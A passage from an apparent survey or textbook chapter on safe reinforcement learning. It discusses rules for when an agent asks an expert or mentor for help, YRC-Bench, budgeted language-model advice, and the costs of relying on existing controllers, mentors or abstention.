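Practical systems need less demanding rules for when to ask for help, and how well those rules work depends on the environment. Earlier sections described using ensemble disagreement to warn a human supervisor in CoinRun and to request expert demonstrations in driving. *YRC-Bench* (2025) provides a common test for such rules, in which an agent has to decide when to yield control to an expert. It covers 19 environments, made up of 11 Procgen games, three grid worlds and five robot manipulation tasks.

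Several of the rules in the benchmark use only the policy's output. Under one rule, the policy calls the expert when its two most probable actions have nearly equal probabilities. A policy that gives them 51% and 49% would call the expert, but one that gives a wrong action 99% would act without help. These rules need little computation, but they miss the confident errors that matter most for safety.

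For the games and grid worlds, the experts are policies trained with PPO in the test environments. This makes the experiments practical and repeatable, but these experts always answer immediately, never get tired and have already mastered the environment. A human mentor in a new environment may have none of these advantages. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers within a single time step, which is plausible for a surgeon supervising a slow robot but not for a driver whose car is already skidding.

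*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that can ask a language model for advice only a limited number of times. In one experiment, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, when every method had only about one question left. They acknowledge that this experiment can't show which method asks best after a change, but it does show that an agent that uses its questions early can run out before the environment becomes unfamiliar. The researchers propose holding some questions in reserve but have not yet tested this.

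A constructed test in the same paper supports the idea behind local generalization. With a limit of 12 questions, a predictor that used the features of a situation could judge how reliable advice would be in situations it had never asked about, while one that treated each situation separately had to ask about each one first. On a larger task, however, the benefit of the advice was smaller than the penalty for asking. In the pilot, asking at every step scored −1.38 and −0.45 on two tasks after subtracting this penalty, compared with 0.18 and 0.75 for never asking. These scores measure reward, not safety, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

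### What each source costs

An existing controller supplies data without adding danger, but it limits the new policy to small changes. It is a good choice when the environment is stable and the machine runs all day anyway, unless the controller is safe only because it avoids the useful part of the task. For example, a controller that never enters the icy half of a yard collects no data there, however long it runs.

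A mentor can cover situations that no controller has met, and Cohen and Hutter point out that a known-safe controller can also take the mentor's place. Relying on a mentor requires the mentor's attention, and the protection is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are all relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent that learns from a careless driver can meet them and still crash. They suggest that it may be better not to attempt an application if no available mentor is nearly always safe.

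Sometimes neither source exists. The first robot to enter a collapsed building has no predecessor there, and the people outside may know no more about the floor than it does. If the robot can stand still safely, it can do so whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut's work on abstaining without a mentor proves that a cautious agent's average shortfall then shrinks to zero, as long as its situations are all drawn from one fixed distribution. The agent can learn from familiar cases and use what it learns to handle more situations.

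This lets the agent stay in the corridor outside the two doors, alive but no closer to its goal. If the corridor is on fire, the agent can't stay there safely and has to act on what it learned in simulation. Its chance of surviving then depends on whether the simulators correctly represented which door is safe.
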